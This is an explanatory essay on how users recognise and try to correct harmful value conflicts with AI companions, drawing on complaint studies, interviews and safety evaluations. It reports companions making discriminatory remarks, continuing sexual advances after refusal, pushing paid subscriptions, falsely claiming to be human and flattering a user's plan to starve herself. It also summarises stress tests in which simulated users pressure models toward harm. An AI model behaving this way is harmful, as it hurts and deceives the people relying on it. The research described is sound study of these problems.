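# How users understand and negotiate the values of AI companions

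## AI companions, their values and the user's part in shaping them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, and Replika is one of the older examples. Character.AI, Talkie and Xingye let users write characters and publish them for other people to chat with. The Chinese company MiniMax lists Talkie and Xingye among its consumer products in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Other people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, the makers of those chatbots did not design them as companions and say that such use is rare. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, count both kinds as AI companions. They say both have a persona that the user can customise,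 a memory that supports a connection over time, and room for emotional or sexual intimacy.

How many people have an AI companion depends heavily on what one counts. In February 2026, 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Three months later Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet. But a person entered that group by having used a language model in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, and amusing oneself was among them. Only a fifth of the group had turned to AI for company when lonely. That comes to about 5% of adult internet users, so the two surveys disagree much less than their headline numbers suggest. (A smaller survey, Verasight's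 *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), found 8% of US adults calling themselves frequent users of companion apps. The question did not define the term, and some respondents may have had ordinary chatbots in mind.)

Young people use AI companions more than older people do. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion.

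General-purpose chatbots account for much of this. Among the 27% in the American survey, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies a Reddit forum where more than 75,000 members discuss romantic AI companions, most of which run on ChatGPT.

### Values, and what it means to express one

"Value" here means "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition from the researchers Alan Borning and Michael Muller (2012). This covers religious duties, political convictions and a wish to be left alone. In *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) classify values using a theory from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

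Values, for Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, are beliefs bound up with emotion. They name goals that a person thinks worth pursuing, they apply across situations, and each person ranks them. The ranking does a lot of the work. Two people can both care about kindness and about success, and still quarrel because they put them in a different order. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values:

| Value | What matters to someone who ranks it high | Focus |
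|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating for oneself | Personal |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Personal |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Personal |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise as competence | Personal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Personal |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Social |
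| Conformity | Restraint from acts that would upset others or break social rules | Social |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Social |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Social |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Social |

The last column follows Schwartz's *Understanding values* (2022). Values with a personal focus mainly govern how people express their own interests and characteristics, while those with a social focus mainly govern how people relate to others and affect others' interests. Security and universalism sit on the boundary because they also influence how people pursue their own interests.

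Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, share a motivation, while values on opposite sides conflict. He gives the example of a 2002–3 European survey in which more than 35,000 people said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who ranked tradition and conformity high tended to disagree, while people who ranked universalism or hedonism high tended to agree. A user meets the same conflict when she mentions her girlfriend to an AI companion and it replies that the relationship is unnatural.

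Applying the theory to chatbots stretches it, though, because Schwartz built it to describe people, who have priorities and must trade them off. When Xiao and colleagues apply it to a quarrel between a person and a chatbot, the labels identify which concern is at stake for the user, but they don't establish that the chatbot has priorities of its own.

A companion expresses a value when its words, or its actions within a role-play, favour that value over another. *Model vs. User* (2026) studies whose values prevail over a long conversation. In one of its housing scenarios, a person can stay somewhere secure or move somewhere that suits them better but is less certain. A reply that urges the move expresses self-direction, and one that urges staying expresses security. Readers can identify the value from the text without deciding whether there is a conviction behind it. *Probing the Structure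 and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also studies value expression in language models.

Users' views about the mental capacities of AI are more mixed than outsiders tend to assume. Banks and Li recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum to chat with a Replika companion. Before the chat, participants rated AI's mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.24 for capacities to do things, such as planning and remembering, and 2.31 for capacities to feel, such as pain and joy. But people who doubt that a companion can feel can still be hurt by it. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, interviewed a woman who had held a virtual wedding with her companion. She knew that an algorithm drove its behaviour, but its discriminatory remarks still hurt her deeply. A *value conflict*, in which the companion's words or actions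 clash with what the user considers important, can therefore be real for the user even if it is unclear whether the companion can feel.

Chatbots may also influence their users' values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward the personal-focus half of the table.

### Where a companion's character comes from

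The *persona* is the character a companion plays. On the dedicated apps, a user typically writes a background, some opening lines and some sample dialogue, and the model continues in the same manner. People put real effort into this, and one of Fan and colleagues' interviewees wrote thousand-word character introductions. In a general-purpose chatbot, the persona may be just a few standing instructions. In the American survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions for how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality.

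A persona affects a companion's replies because it is part of the *context*, the text the model works from each time it replies. The context also includes the company's instructions and earlier messages. It has a maximum length, so in a long relationship the oldest messages eventually drop out. The usual remedy is *memory*, in which the app stores some information about the user or the relationship and adds it to the context of later conversations. If a user asks in March for no more jokes about her weight, the request affects a reply in June only if something in the June context still reflects it, or if the company has since trained the model differently.

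*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of merit. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, told Axios that it remains the hardest problem in companion AI, and 35% of the companion users in the American survey said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. OpenAI described its GPT-4o model as "overly flattering or agreeable", and Lee and colleagues suggest that this may have made users more attached than the company intended. Users who try to change a companion's values by objecting to them will often get instant agreement, but because of sycophancy, that agreement is weak evidence that anything has changed.

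An AI companion's persona runs on a model that a company has already trained to favour some replies over others. MiniMax, for example, runs both Talkie and Xingye on a single model called M2-her, according to results that Kosmo carried. Any preferences MiniMax trained into that model therefore underlie every character on both apps.

Companies have several ways of setting these norms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, and training moves the model toward the kind they prefer. A company can also write down its principles, as OpenAI does for its own models in the published Model Spec. Fan and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, in which developers give a model a list of principles, have it use them to compare replies, and train on the comparisons. A simpler method is to put hidden instructions, which the user normally doesn't see, into the model's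 context. Companies can also use filters, which are separate from the model, to block or delete messages.

Users of general-purpose chatbots often experience these layers as separate from the companion. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish a companion's *agency* (its perceived capacity to act intentionally) from its *autonomy* (how much freedom the platform allows it). For example, a user can believe that her companion has opinions but blame the company when the companion doesn't answer.

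All of these methods produce norms for everyone at once, which causes problems for particular relationships. Many people deliberately write jealous, threatening characters, and Xiao and colleagues note that provocation and transgression are often part of the fantasy. Someone who came for comfort after a controlling marriage may find the same lines unbearable. A rule strict enough for that person would spoil the story for the others, and it is impossible to tell from a line alone who is reading it. Fan and colleagues argue more generally that norms set by experts for all users struggle to accommodate differences between individuals and communities, and miss problems that surface only in use. Companies also change their decisions. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified adults, but it had abandoned the plan by March 2026. Both decisions applied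 to every romantic relationship on the platform.

I

### User-driven value alignment

Some users try to align their AI companions themselves. Fan and colleagues named this *user-driven value alignment* in a paper released in 2024 and published in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In their definition, users identify, challenge and try to correct AI behaviour that they perceive as harmful, hoping to bring it closer to their own values. The definition covers attempts made during everyday use, including those that fail.

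The researchers collected 77 complaints about discriminatory remarks from seven social media platforms, then interviewed 20 people who had tried to correct a companion. They also asked the interviewees to go back to the offending companion and think aloud while they tried to re-align it. All 20 had used companion apps for more than six months and for at least five hours a week. The study is good evidence that the practice exists and of how committed users go about it, but not of how common it is, since the researchers sought out people who had done it. Among American companion users, 28% have given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them. This is a hint that milder forms of the practice are widespread, though many of those instructions presumably have nothing to do with harm.

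Two related practices are easy to confuse with this one. One is training feedback. For example, a user whose companion says her pink hair looks ugly, as happened to one interviewee, might press a thumbs-down button. This gives the company a piece of data, and the company decides whether and when to use it and what lesson to draw. Meanwhile, her companion behaves as before. Fan and colleagues object to this arrangement because the user contributes to alignment without directly controlling it.

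She might instead post a screenshot and ask whether other people's companions make similar remarks. If others then test theirs and compare results, they are doing *user-driven algorithm auditing*, in which ordinary users find and examine a system's faults, often ones that expert auditors have missed. Auditing can show that a problem is widespread, which is hard for one user to do alone. But it doesn't fix the problem, so the companion may keep insulting her hair.

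User-driven value alignment begins when a user tries to change the companion by telling it that a remark hurt, arguing with it, or rewriting its description. In practice, people mix all three. Fan and colleagues found that users posted complaints on forums and received advice on which settings to change, along with suggestions to report the problem to the developers.

There is a sensible order for dealing with a conflict of values with a companion, though an angry user will rarely keep to it. The user first needs to recognise that the conflict is about values, and is not a misreading or a villain playing the part she wrote. Next she looks for the source, because it limits which remedies can work. If a sentence in the character's description keeps producing an insult, arguing with the character does little. Then she can respond in the conversation and, if the problem comes back, change the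 persona, the chat history or the memory. After that she has to check whether the problem is gone, preferably in a fresh conversation and without prompting the answer she wants, since a sycophantic model will apologise for nearly anything. If the problem persists, it probably lies in the model or the company's rules. She can't edit those, so she can only press the company to change them.

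## Recognising a harmful value conflict

The wording of a reply doesn't settle whether a conflict is harmful, so Xiao and colleagues used two criteria to identify a *harmful value conflict* in public complaints about AI companions. The post had to describe a disagreement between the user and the companion over values, norms or acceptable behaviour. The user also had to present the episode as distressing or unacceptable, for instance by complaining about it or objecting on moral grounds.

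The first test rules out plain malfunctions. A companion that forgets the user's birthday may hurt her, but this involves no disagreement. Xiao and colleagues also treat company interventions separately, such as a filter that deletes a message mid-argument, although these can make a conflict worse. Misgendering is a borderline case. Fan and colleagues quote a transgender user whose companion writes amazing replies that get the user's gender wrong. Misgendering is probably just a mistake if the companion accepts the correction, but it is a disagreement if the companion answers that the user is not a real woman, as one did in Xiao and colleagues' collection.

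The second test separates harm from dark role-play. Xiao and colleagues excluded quarrels that the user had wanted, however aggressive they looked. When a post mixed storytelling with genuine complaint, two researchers discussed it and decided based on how the user had framed it.

Whether a companion's prejudice bothers a user can depend heavily on what the user wanted. One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees didn't much mind prejudice from a playboy character they had chosen on purpose, and even found it fitting, but objected when their AI boyfriend assumed that Asian girls are easy to bully. What a user objects to can also change over time. A Reddit user who liked to play chubby characters noticed that companions would start out friendly and end up insulting, which was funny at first but "really annoying" after enough repetitions. So a user who applies the test to her own chat has to ask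 whether she wanted this scene and whether she still does. A moderator or designer who has only the transcript often can't answer that, and would have to ask her.

Under this test, the user decides what counts as harm. Xiao and colleagues deliberately don't ask whether the companion's position was right or the user's boundary reasonable. A man who is furious that his companion defended a gay colleague meets both tests, just as the colleague would if a companion insulted him. The label therefore shows that someone is upset about a clash of values, but not who should give way.

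### Two cases

In an exchange posted on Reddit, a user tells her companion that she is a lesbian and that everyone should be accepted for who they are. The companion replies that it would be better if she tried being bisexual. The exchange passes the first test because they disagree about whether her orientation needs changing, and the second because she posted it as a complaint. The value at stake is universalism in Schwartz's scheme, since she appealed to the acceptance of all people, and Xiao and colleagues classify it that way.

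In the other, harder case, a user plays a police officer questioning a man, played by the companion, about breaking into someone's house. The man explains that he wanted the woman there. When the officer points out that she clearly said no, he answers, "So what?" This case passes both tests because the clash is over consent, which is a matter of acceptable behaviour, and the user posted it on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu as a complaint. The value is conformity, which covers restraint from acts that break social rules. The case is harder because villains are supposed to talk like this, and many people would call it a good scene. If the user had posted the same dialogue to show off the story, it would have failed the second test.

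### What users complain about

Xiao and colleagues searched six social media platforms, in English and Chinese, for posts from January 2023 to August 2024. They found 146 that passed both tests, and assigned each to one of Schwartz's ten values:

| Value | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 37 | A companion tells a lesbian to try being bisexual |
| Conformity | 25 | A character shrugs off a woman's refusal |
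| Power | 23 | A character says the lives of lower-class people don't concern him |
| Security | 21 | An AI nurse tells an injured user who is about to pass out not to worry |
| Hedonism | 11 | A virtual husband attacks the user's karaoke and whiskey habits |
| Self-direction | 9 | An AI father calls his son stubborn for wanting a different career |
| Tradition | 8 | A companion tells a transgender woman that a real woman would wear skirts |
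| Achievement | 5 | A companion pushes the user to work overtime for a promotion |
| Stimulation | 4 | A companion unplugs the television during a horror film, then yells |
| Benevolence | 3 | A companion insists that it is acting for the user's own good |

The top four values account for nearly three-quarters of the posts. People complained mostly about discrimination, contempt, broken rules and neglect of their safety, and much less about differences of taste.

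The exact ranking is less reliable because some complaints are labelled by the user's value and others by the companion's. The lesbian user's complaint was classed under universalism, her own value, while the transgender woman's was classed under tradition, her companion's value. Both companions had rejected who the user is, and a different convention would have put the two complaints in the same row.

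Fan and colleagues had earlier studied only discrimination, in more depth. They chose 77 posts that described an incident clearly and had drawn a lot of discussion, from Reddit, TikTok and five Chinese platforms (Xiaohongshu, Douban, Baidu Tieba, Weibo and Zhihu). They also interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints: 11 women, six men and three nonbinary people, aged 18 to 38, from six countries.

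Each interview lasted one to two hours. The interviewees first recalled the incident they had posted about and explained why it had offended them, then thought aloud as they tried to correct the companion. Afterwards they looked for a new conversation that might produce discriminatory remarks, and tended to seek out characters such as playboys and racists. The interviews therefore show in detail how experienced users recognise and handle discrimination, but the number of offensive remarks in them cannot be used to estimate how common such remarks are in ordinary use.

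From the posts and interviews, Fan and colleagues distinguished six kinds of discrimination that users perceive:

- **Misogyny** (48 posts). A companion told a Reddit user that it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman".
- **LGBTQ+ bias** (30 posts). A TikTok user complained that the AI portrayed every gay man as flamboyant and fashion-loving.
- **Appearance bias.** When a user on Baidu Tieba mentioned being short, the AI assumed that the user wanted to be carried and talked down to.
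- **Ableism.** During an argument, a companion threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window.
- **Racism.** A character told a user born in India that its past dealings with people from India had not gone well.
- **Socioeconomic bias.** A companion turned an interviewee down for being poor, then confessed its love once the interviewee wrote that they had become a billionaire.

The two counts add up to 78, one more than the number of posts, so at least one post must fall under more than one heading. All 20 interviewees also mentioned discrimination against women. Fan and colleagues suggest that misogyny dominates partly because most of the complaints come from women, who are more alert to it. The results also depend on the search terms, which included "misogyny", "homophobia", "ableism" and "classism". The six kinds of discrimination closely match the search terms, although searching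 for "religion" produced no religious category. The study could easily have missed kinds of discrimination that the researchers didn't search for.

These are also kinds of *perceived* discrimination. One interviewee counted it as LGBTQ+ bias when a female companion said she didn't like girls and turned her down. Another person might say the character was simply straight.

### Unwanted sexual behaviour

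Replika users complained in app reviews, so researchers can compare the number of complaints with the number of other reviews. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with 154,315 English reviews written on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept those with a negative tone, leaving 35,105. A language model flagged reviews that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. The researchers checked these by hand and removed 240 false positives, leaving 800.

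That is about 2% of the negative reviews, and probably an undercount. The researchers checked the reviews that the model flagged, but apart from a trial set of 500, they didn't check the ones it didn't flag. They also excluded every review longer than 68 tokens (roughly 50 words), and a detailed account of an incident can easily be longer than that.

The most common specific complaint, in 177 reviews, was that Replika continued its advances after the user had objected. Another 106 described unwanted photo exchanges, in which it sent sexual pictures or asked the user for photos. In 93, users said the advances led to an offer of a paid subscription. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

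The 85 reviews in which a safety feature failed are the most useful for judging what counts as wanted. Users had voted replies down, told Replika to stop, or picked a relationship type that should have excluded romance. One had chosen "brother" for that reason, and Replika still made advances. People who chose "romantic partner" also complained, including one who had paid for the setting and described what followed as assault. Choosing a romantic companion doesn't mean accepting everything it might do, so the second test still applies within a romance.

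The complaints also rose and fell with the company's decisions. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. (The paper's text says December 2023, but its data end before then.) Italy's data protection agency later barred the app from using Italian users' personal data. The developers then restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply. This timing doesn't prove what caused the behaviour, but it makes it hard to attribute all of it to individual users and their chats.

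### Why it feels like betrayal

One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees felt "utterly hopeless" when an AI boyfriend suddenly said something discriminatory, and compared it to betrayal by a friend. Like the other interviewees, this person already knew that a companion is software, but was still hurt.

Fan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that these users have a *parasocial relationship* with the companion, a one-sided attachment like those people form with celebrities and fictional characters. People can become attached without believing that the other party feels anything. The attachment grows as they spend time with the companion and it meets their needs. One interviewee put two AIs in conversation with each other, thought of them as "cyber parents", and said that watching them chat filled a void left by childhood. Users who are attached in this way come to expect care, and a discriminatory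 remark violates that expectation.

The user may also have come to the companion for comfort about the thing it then attacks. The interviewee with the AI boyfriend had turned to a companion after being bullied, and it said that fat girls in high school are nobodies. The same words in a stranger's post would have been one more insult, but this interviewee had few friends offline and had gone to the companion to get away from insults.

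Leaving is also hard. Another interviewee knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem but couldn't let go of the memories in it. Xiao and colleagues make the similar point that a companion's user has to judge whether a message was wrong, as on an ordinary platform, and also whether the companion has become unsafe to stay with.

Users who know their companion is software can also come to doubt it. After the discriminatory remarks, the interviewee who had held a virtual wedding began to suspect that someone was deliberately controlling her companion. Some Replika reviewers were convinced that employees were typing the messages, and in several cases the chatbot had claimed to be human or to be watching through the camera. Part of these users' distress was the fear that a real person was behind the chatbot.

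Fan and colleagues interviewed only heavy users, so a sense of betrayal may well be rarer among people who chat with a companion occasionally.

### What complaints cannot show

Complaints show that a kind of conflict happens, but they're a poor guide to how often. Xiao and colleagues warn that the posts they collected overrepresent intense and memorable episodes, and that their counts describe only their own dataset. Nobody knows how many conversations produced the 146 posts. The Replika study does have a denominator, the number of reviews, but one review may cover a single message or months of them.

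Posted complaints leave out users who stay silent. Some people just regenerate the reply, and others delete the app or are too embarrassed to post about an AI boyfriend. Fan and colleagues also raise the possibility that long exposure to a biased companion makes its remarks seem normal, in which case those users would see nothing to complain about.

The samples are also old. The Replika reviews end in October 2023 and the posts in Xiao and colleagues' sample end in August 2024. Companies have replaced their models since. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison. It tested ten models as companions. A second model played a user and pushed for a particular kind of harmful behaviour, such as hate speech, control or manipulation. The model under test received only its character description and the conversation so far. A third model judged whether it had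 produced that behaviour.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 3.8% of these conversations, compared with 36.5% for the company's older GPT-4o mini. But newer models are not always safer, since ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, also from 2026, behaved unsafely in 40.6%. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model, failed 27% of the tests for infidelity.

The share of unsafe conversations also rose with length, from 9.8% of those with one reply to 28.1% of those with seven, averaged over the ten models. In most of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, the first reply was safe, so a user who tries out a new companion for a minute or two learns rather little about it.

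These stress tests rely on invented users and measure how easily a model gives in under pressure. Many of the people in the complaint studies had applied no pressure and were upset because the remark was unprompted. The tests also ran the models without the filters and hidden instructions that a companion app may add.

Evidence on the apps themselves is thinner. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five popular apps, including Replika and Nomi, and found that erotica is still prevalent. On the app Linky, the opening screen showed characters whose descriptions suggested incest, and characters or strangers sent messages unprompted. They also collected 13,984 Play Store reviews from April 2025 to April 2026, but examined only the 20 closest matches for each behaviour, so their results can't show whether unwanted advances have become rarer since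 the Replika study.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested two live apps, Replika and Character.AI, with nine simulated users, including some with depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. They steered the conversations towards risky subjects and had a language model label each reply. The model labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's as harmful. Very few of the harmful replies were hostile. About 91% of all Replika's replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. When a simulated user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika praised her for taking responsibility and promised to help her stick to the plan.

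The scenarios weren't designed to check whether the apps insult women or gay people unprompted, so they don't show that such remarks have stopped. They do expose a gap in the two tests. Replika and the simulated user agreed about the fast, and a real user in her place might have felt grateful. Without disagreement or distress, the exchange meets neither test, although it may be more dangerous than most of the quarrels people post about.

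## Finding out where a companion's statement comes from

A Reddit user was playing a woman with forearm crutches when a companion called her a "low-value woman". "Who taught these bots misogyny?" the user asked, and concluded that the bots must be learning it from other users, since this character wasn't a misogynist. Fan and colleagues, who quote the post, report that it drew 529 upvotes and 97 comments. The user sensibly considered the character's description and ruled it out, but then settled on one of several remaining sources. The choice matters because someone who blames other users will try different remedies from someone who blames the company.

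### Machine, baby and cosplayer

Such guesses are *folk theories*, users' own informal explanations of how a system works. Fan and colleagues found three such theories among their 20 interviewees.

Seventeen users described the companion as a machine that runs on algorithms and data. They blamed the training data, poor technical design or the developers' biases. One said that the manipulative talk of pick-up artists is common in society, so it would be in the training data too. Users who think this way rewind the chat, regenerate or rewrite the reply, or give it a low rating.

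All 20 interviewees also described the companion as a baby that absorbs whatever people say to it and needs patient guidance. In this view, the companion says bad things because irresponsible users taught it to. One interviewee compared such users to "bad parents teaching the AI Baby bad things". The remedy is to teach it better, through reasoning, gentle persuasion or a show of anger.

Eleven users saw the companion as a cosplayer, who acts out a role's prejudices without understanding them. One of these users enjoyed the love of an AI "rich lady" until they asked what she thought of poor people and were disheartened by her harsh answer. If a statement comes from the role, the user can rewrite the character's description or object outside the story in an out-of-character message, often written in brackets.

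People don't have to pick one theory. Going by the paper's lists of who said what, nine interviewees held all three and only one held a single theory. The theory doesn't fix the remedy either. Seven people got angry with a companion in the hope of an apology, and all seven were among those who called it a machine. (The labels are also the researchers' own, and calling a chatbot a baby in an interview may sometimes be just a figure of speech.)

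### Five possible sources

Each theory gets part of the system right. A reply depends on the text in the model's context and on the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that it uses to turn input into output. Several people can contribute to the text in the context. A filter may then block or replace the model's output.

| Source | Who can change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
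| Trained weights | The company | Until the company retrains or replaces the model |
| Hidden instructions and filters | The company | Until the company changes them again |
| Persona | Whoever created the character, who may be a stranger | Until the creator edits it |
| Stored memory | The app, and on some apps the user | Until the record is overwritten, deleted or no longer retrieved |
| Current conversation | The user and the companion, with every message | Until the chat ends or the message drops out of the context |

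In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) draw the main distinction between the first row and the rows below it. Retraining alters the model itself, which they call *constitutive* change. Editing a persona, a memory or a chat alters only the material around the model, which they call *configurative* change. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but the distinction explains much of what users run into.

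For example, what a model learned in training can override its persona instructions. A Character.AI user had specified that a character was 5'3" and shorter than the user, "and he still says he towers over you". Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), who analysed 22,374 discussions on the app's subreddit in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, attribute this to storytelling conventions in the training data, where romantic leads tend to tower over their partners. Training can presumably override an instruction against prejudice in the same way. Fabes and colleagues argue that a persona can suppress a stereotype without removing it from the weights, so it may return in a situation the instruction didn't foresee. (The study they cite for this examined word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's chatbots.) Persona instructions and training can also combine to produce a stereotype.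 A designer who asks only for a "warm and accommodating" woman may elicit one that the instructions don't mention.

Users often suspect the company's instructions or filters when a companion suddenly sounds generic. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) quotes a user whom the bot often interrupted by "slipping my ai partners out of character". An abrupt change of voice is a reasonable clue but not proof, since a long chat can also lose the messages that kept the companion in character.

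On apps where people publish characters for others, a stranger may have written the persona. One Character.AI user guessed that whoever set up a certain bot had "a really strong opinion of the character" and had made it fit that opinion. A user who disagrees can't simply correct the description, so they have to accept the creator's version or find another bot.

Users may not be able to tell whether a companion's statement about them comes from something they said or something the model concluded. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects. Some store only what the user said, while others also store the model's conclusions about her. A companion called Miru saves the model's impressions of the user, whereas an assistant called GAIA keeps its own claims out of memory so that its guesses aren't later treated as facts.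 A companion that keeps telling a user she is oversensitive could therefore be relying on a note that she didn't write and can't see.

Deleting a memory may not get rid of it at once. One assistant in the sample marks a record as deleted but keeps it in storage for a set period. Another program lets memories fade according to a formula that favours emotionally intense ones, so the memory of a bad quarrel could outlast the memory of making up. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it. They couldn't examine commercial apps that don't publish their code, so Replika's memory may work differently.

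### The user's own values, coming back

A companion's replies can also pick up the user's values from the current conversation. Six of Fan and colleagues' interviewees said that companions are like mirrors. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues measured how often Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, behaves this way. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for interpretation more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values on each side. They counted a user's value only if the user stated it, but counted Claude's even if the reply only implied it.

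Huang and colleagues counted a value as mirrored when the same label appeared for both the user and Claude. Mirroring occurred in 20.1% of the conversations where the user expressed a value and Claude supported it, 15.3% of those where Claude reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Claude was supportive in 42.7% of the conversations and resistant in 5.4%. The mirroring rate was much higher for some values, such as self-compassion, which Claude expressed in 68.2% of the cases where the user did.

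The one-in-five figure may understate mirroring because the measure requires an exact match, so a reply about transparency to a user who wants honesty doesn't count. The measure is also biased in the other direction, because the labelling instructions directed the model to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values. Part of the link between support and mirroring therefore comes from the definitions. The method doesn't show who brought up a value first.

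The 20.1% comes from a sample that covered every kind of subjective conversation, so it is not an estimate for AI companions. Most of the sample also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. Still, the figure gives a user some reason to reread her messages before she blames the company. If she has spent an hour playing a snob, that is enough to explain a snobbish reply, but an insult that nothing in the chat led up to needs another explanation.

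### What "teaching" a companion changes

One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees said that a companion usually argues back at first, then gradually comes to agree fully. The change is real and looks like learning, but the model processes the available context afresh for every reply. By the tenth message, that context includes nine rounds of the user's arguments and the character's own concessions, so another concession is a likely continuation.

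Fabes and colleagues describe a mechanism behind some of this adaptation. Researchers have found circuits called *induction heads* inside language models. When a word or part of a word comes up again, the circuit looks back to its earlier appearance, finds what followed it there, and makes the same continuation more likely. In smaller models, removing these circuits eliminated most of the ability to adapt to earlier text. The circuit doesn't change when it runs. It has more text to work on, and when the chat ends, the next one starts with the same circuit in the same state. (Talking a character out of a prejudice presumably involves a good deal more than copying patterns, but the rest of the model stays fixed too.)

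What a user teaches a companion therefore lasts about as long as the text that contains it. Another interviewee felt that the introduction and opening lines at first made up 80% of a companion's personality and the conversation 20%, and that continued gentle talk had reversed the proportions. When the interviewee used a new account, the same companion made discriminatory statements again. The persona was the same, and presumably the model was too, but the new account had no history of their earlier conversations.

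Stored memory can carry a lesson into later chats if the app happens to save it in a useful form. Fabes and colleagues predict that a user who opened a second session with the same character, but without the shared history, would feel she was talking to someone else. They haven't tested this prediction, though the new-account story is consistent with it.

A company could give each user a slightly different model through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights for one person and combines them with the shared ones. But that takes a training run and a separate file for every user, and Fabes and colleagues say it remains rare in deployed systems. They also mention experiments that trained a model on its own conversation history. These worked but damaged other things the model had already learned. So when a user of an ordinary companion app says she has trained it, she has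 almost always changed the text given to the model rather than its weights.

This also shows a weakness in the machine theory's remedies. Even if a user is right that an insult comes from the training data, regenerating the reply may remove the insult but not its cause, because the new reply comes from the same weights and much the same context.

### Can other users corrupt a companion?

Several interviewees feared that strangers were making their companions worse. One worried that people who goad a companion into saying harassing things make it likely to say them to the next person. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known precedent. It began posting racist messages soon after people on Twitter started talking to it.

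The fear that a stranger's abuse last night made a user's companion insult them this morning is mostly wrong. A stranger's messages don't normally enter the context of anyone else's private chat, and the app doesn't retrain the model between chats.

Over months, users' chats can also affect what a companion says, because companies train new models on old chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic uses consumer chats to improve its models if the user allows it, and may also use chats flagged for safety review, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Martisiute reports in *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* that Character.AI also trains on some user data. Companies can choose and filter the chats they use, so training on them could make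 the next model better or worse, and any effect would reach all of that model's users.

Other people also shape a companion before the first message, by creating its persona or writing the text it was trained on. One Character.AI user believed that strangers' "craziest fantasies" had trained the bots to be dominant by default. That may be right, but romance fiction in the training data or a creator who likes dominant men would produce the same behaviour. The user who asked who taught the bots misogyny may well have been right that people did, though not necessarily by chatting with them.

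### When a companion seems to have an agenda

The three folk theories mostly leave out hidden instructions, which can steer every conversation. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it over about a month. (*AI and My Values* (2026) used the same chats to study how well a model infers people's values.) Before each session, one model read the participant's whole chat history, wrote a psychological profile, picked out memories and set goals for the conversation. A second model then wrote Day's replies with all of this in its context.

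The participants didn't know about the goals or that Day's instructions changed on certain dates. Until July 22, the instructions were to dig into a topic and persist if the participant dodged. For the next month, they were to get bored and change the subject, and after that they were to dig again. Eighteen of the 22 participants encountered both versions.

Eleven participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda. In a sense they were right, but the agenda came from text that the researchers' system had supplied. Participants were worse at explaining particular behaviour. One thought Day had learned that they didn't want deeper conversations, but the version they were talking to never had deep conversations with anyone.

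Yun and colleagues then showed the participants their profiles and Day's goals. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, and one called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Yet people still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". One dismissed the disclosure, saying that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum.

Day also refused some requests, and participants generally took this as Day setting its own boundaries. Yun and colleagues couldn't say whether the refusals came from the model provider's default instructions or from its safety training, even though they had written Day's own prompts and could read every message. Users of commercial apps have far less access.

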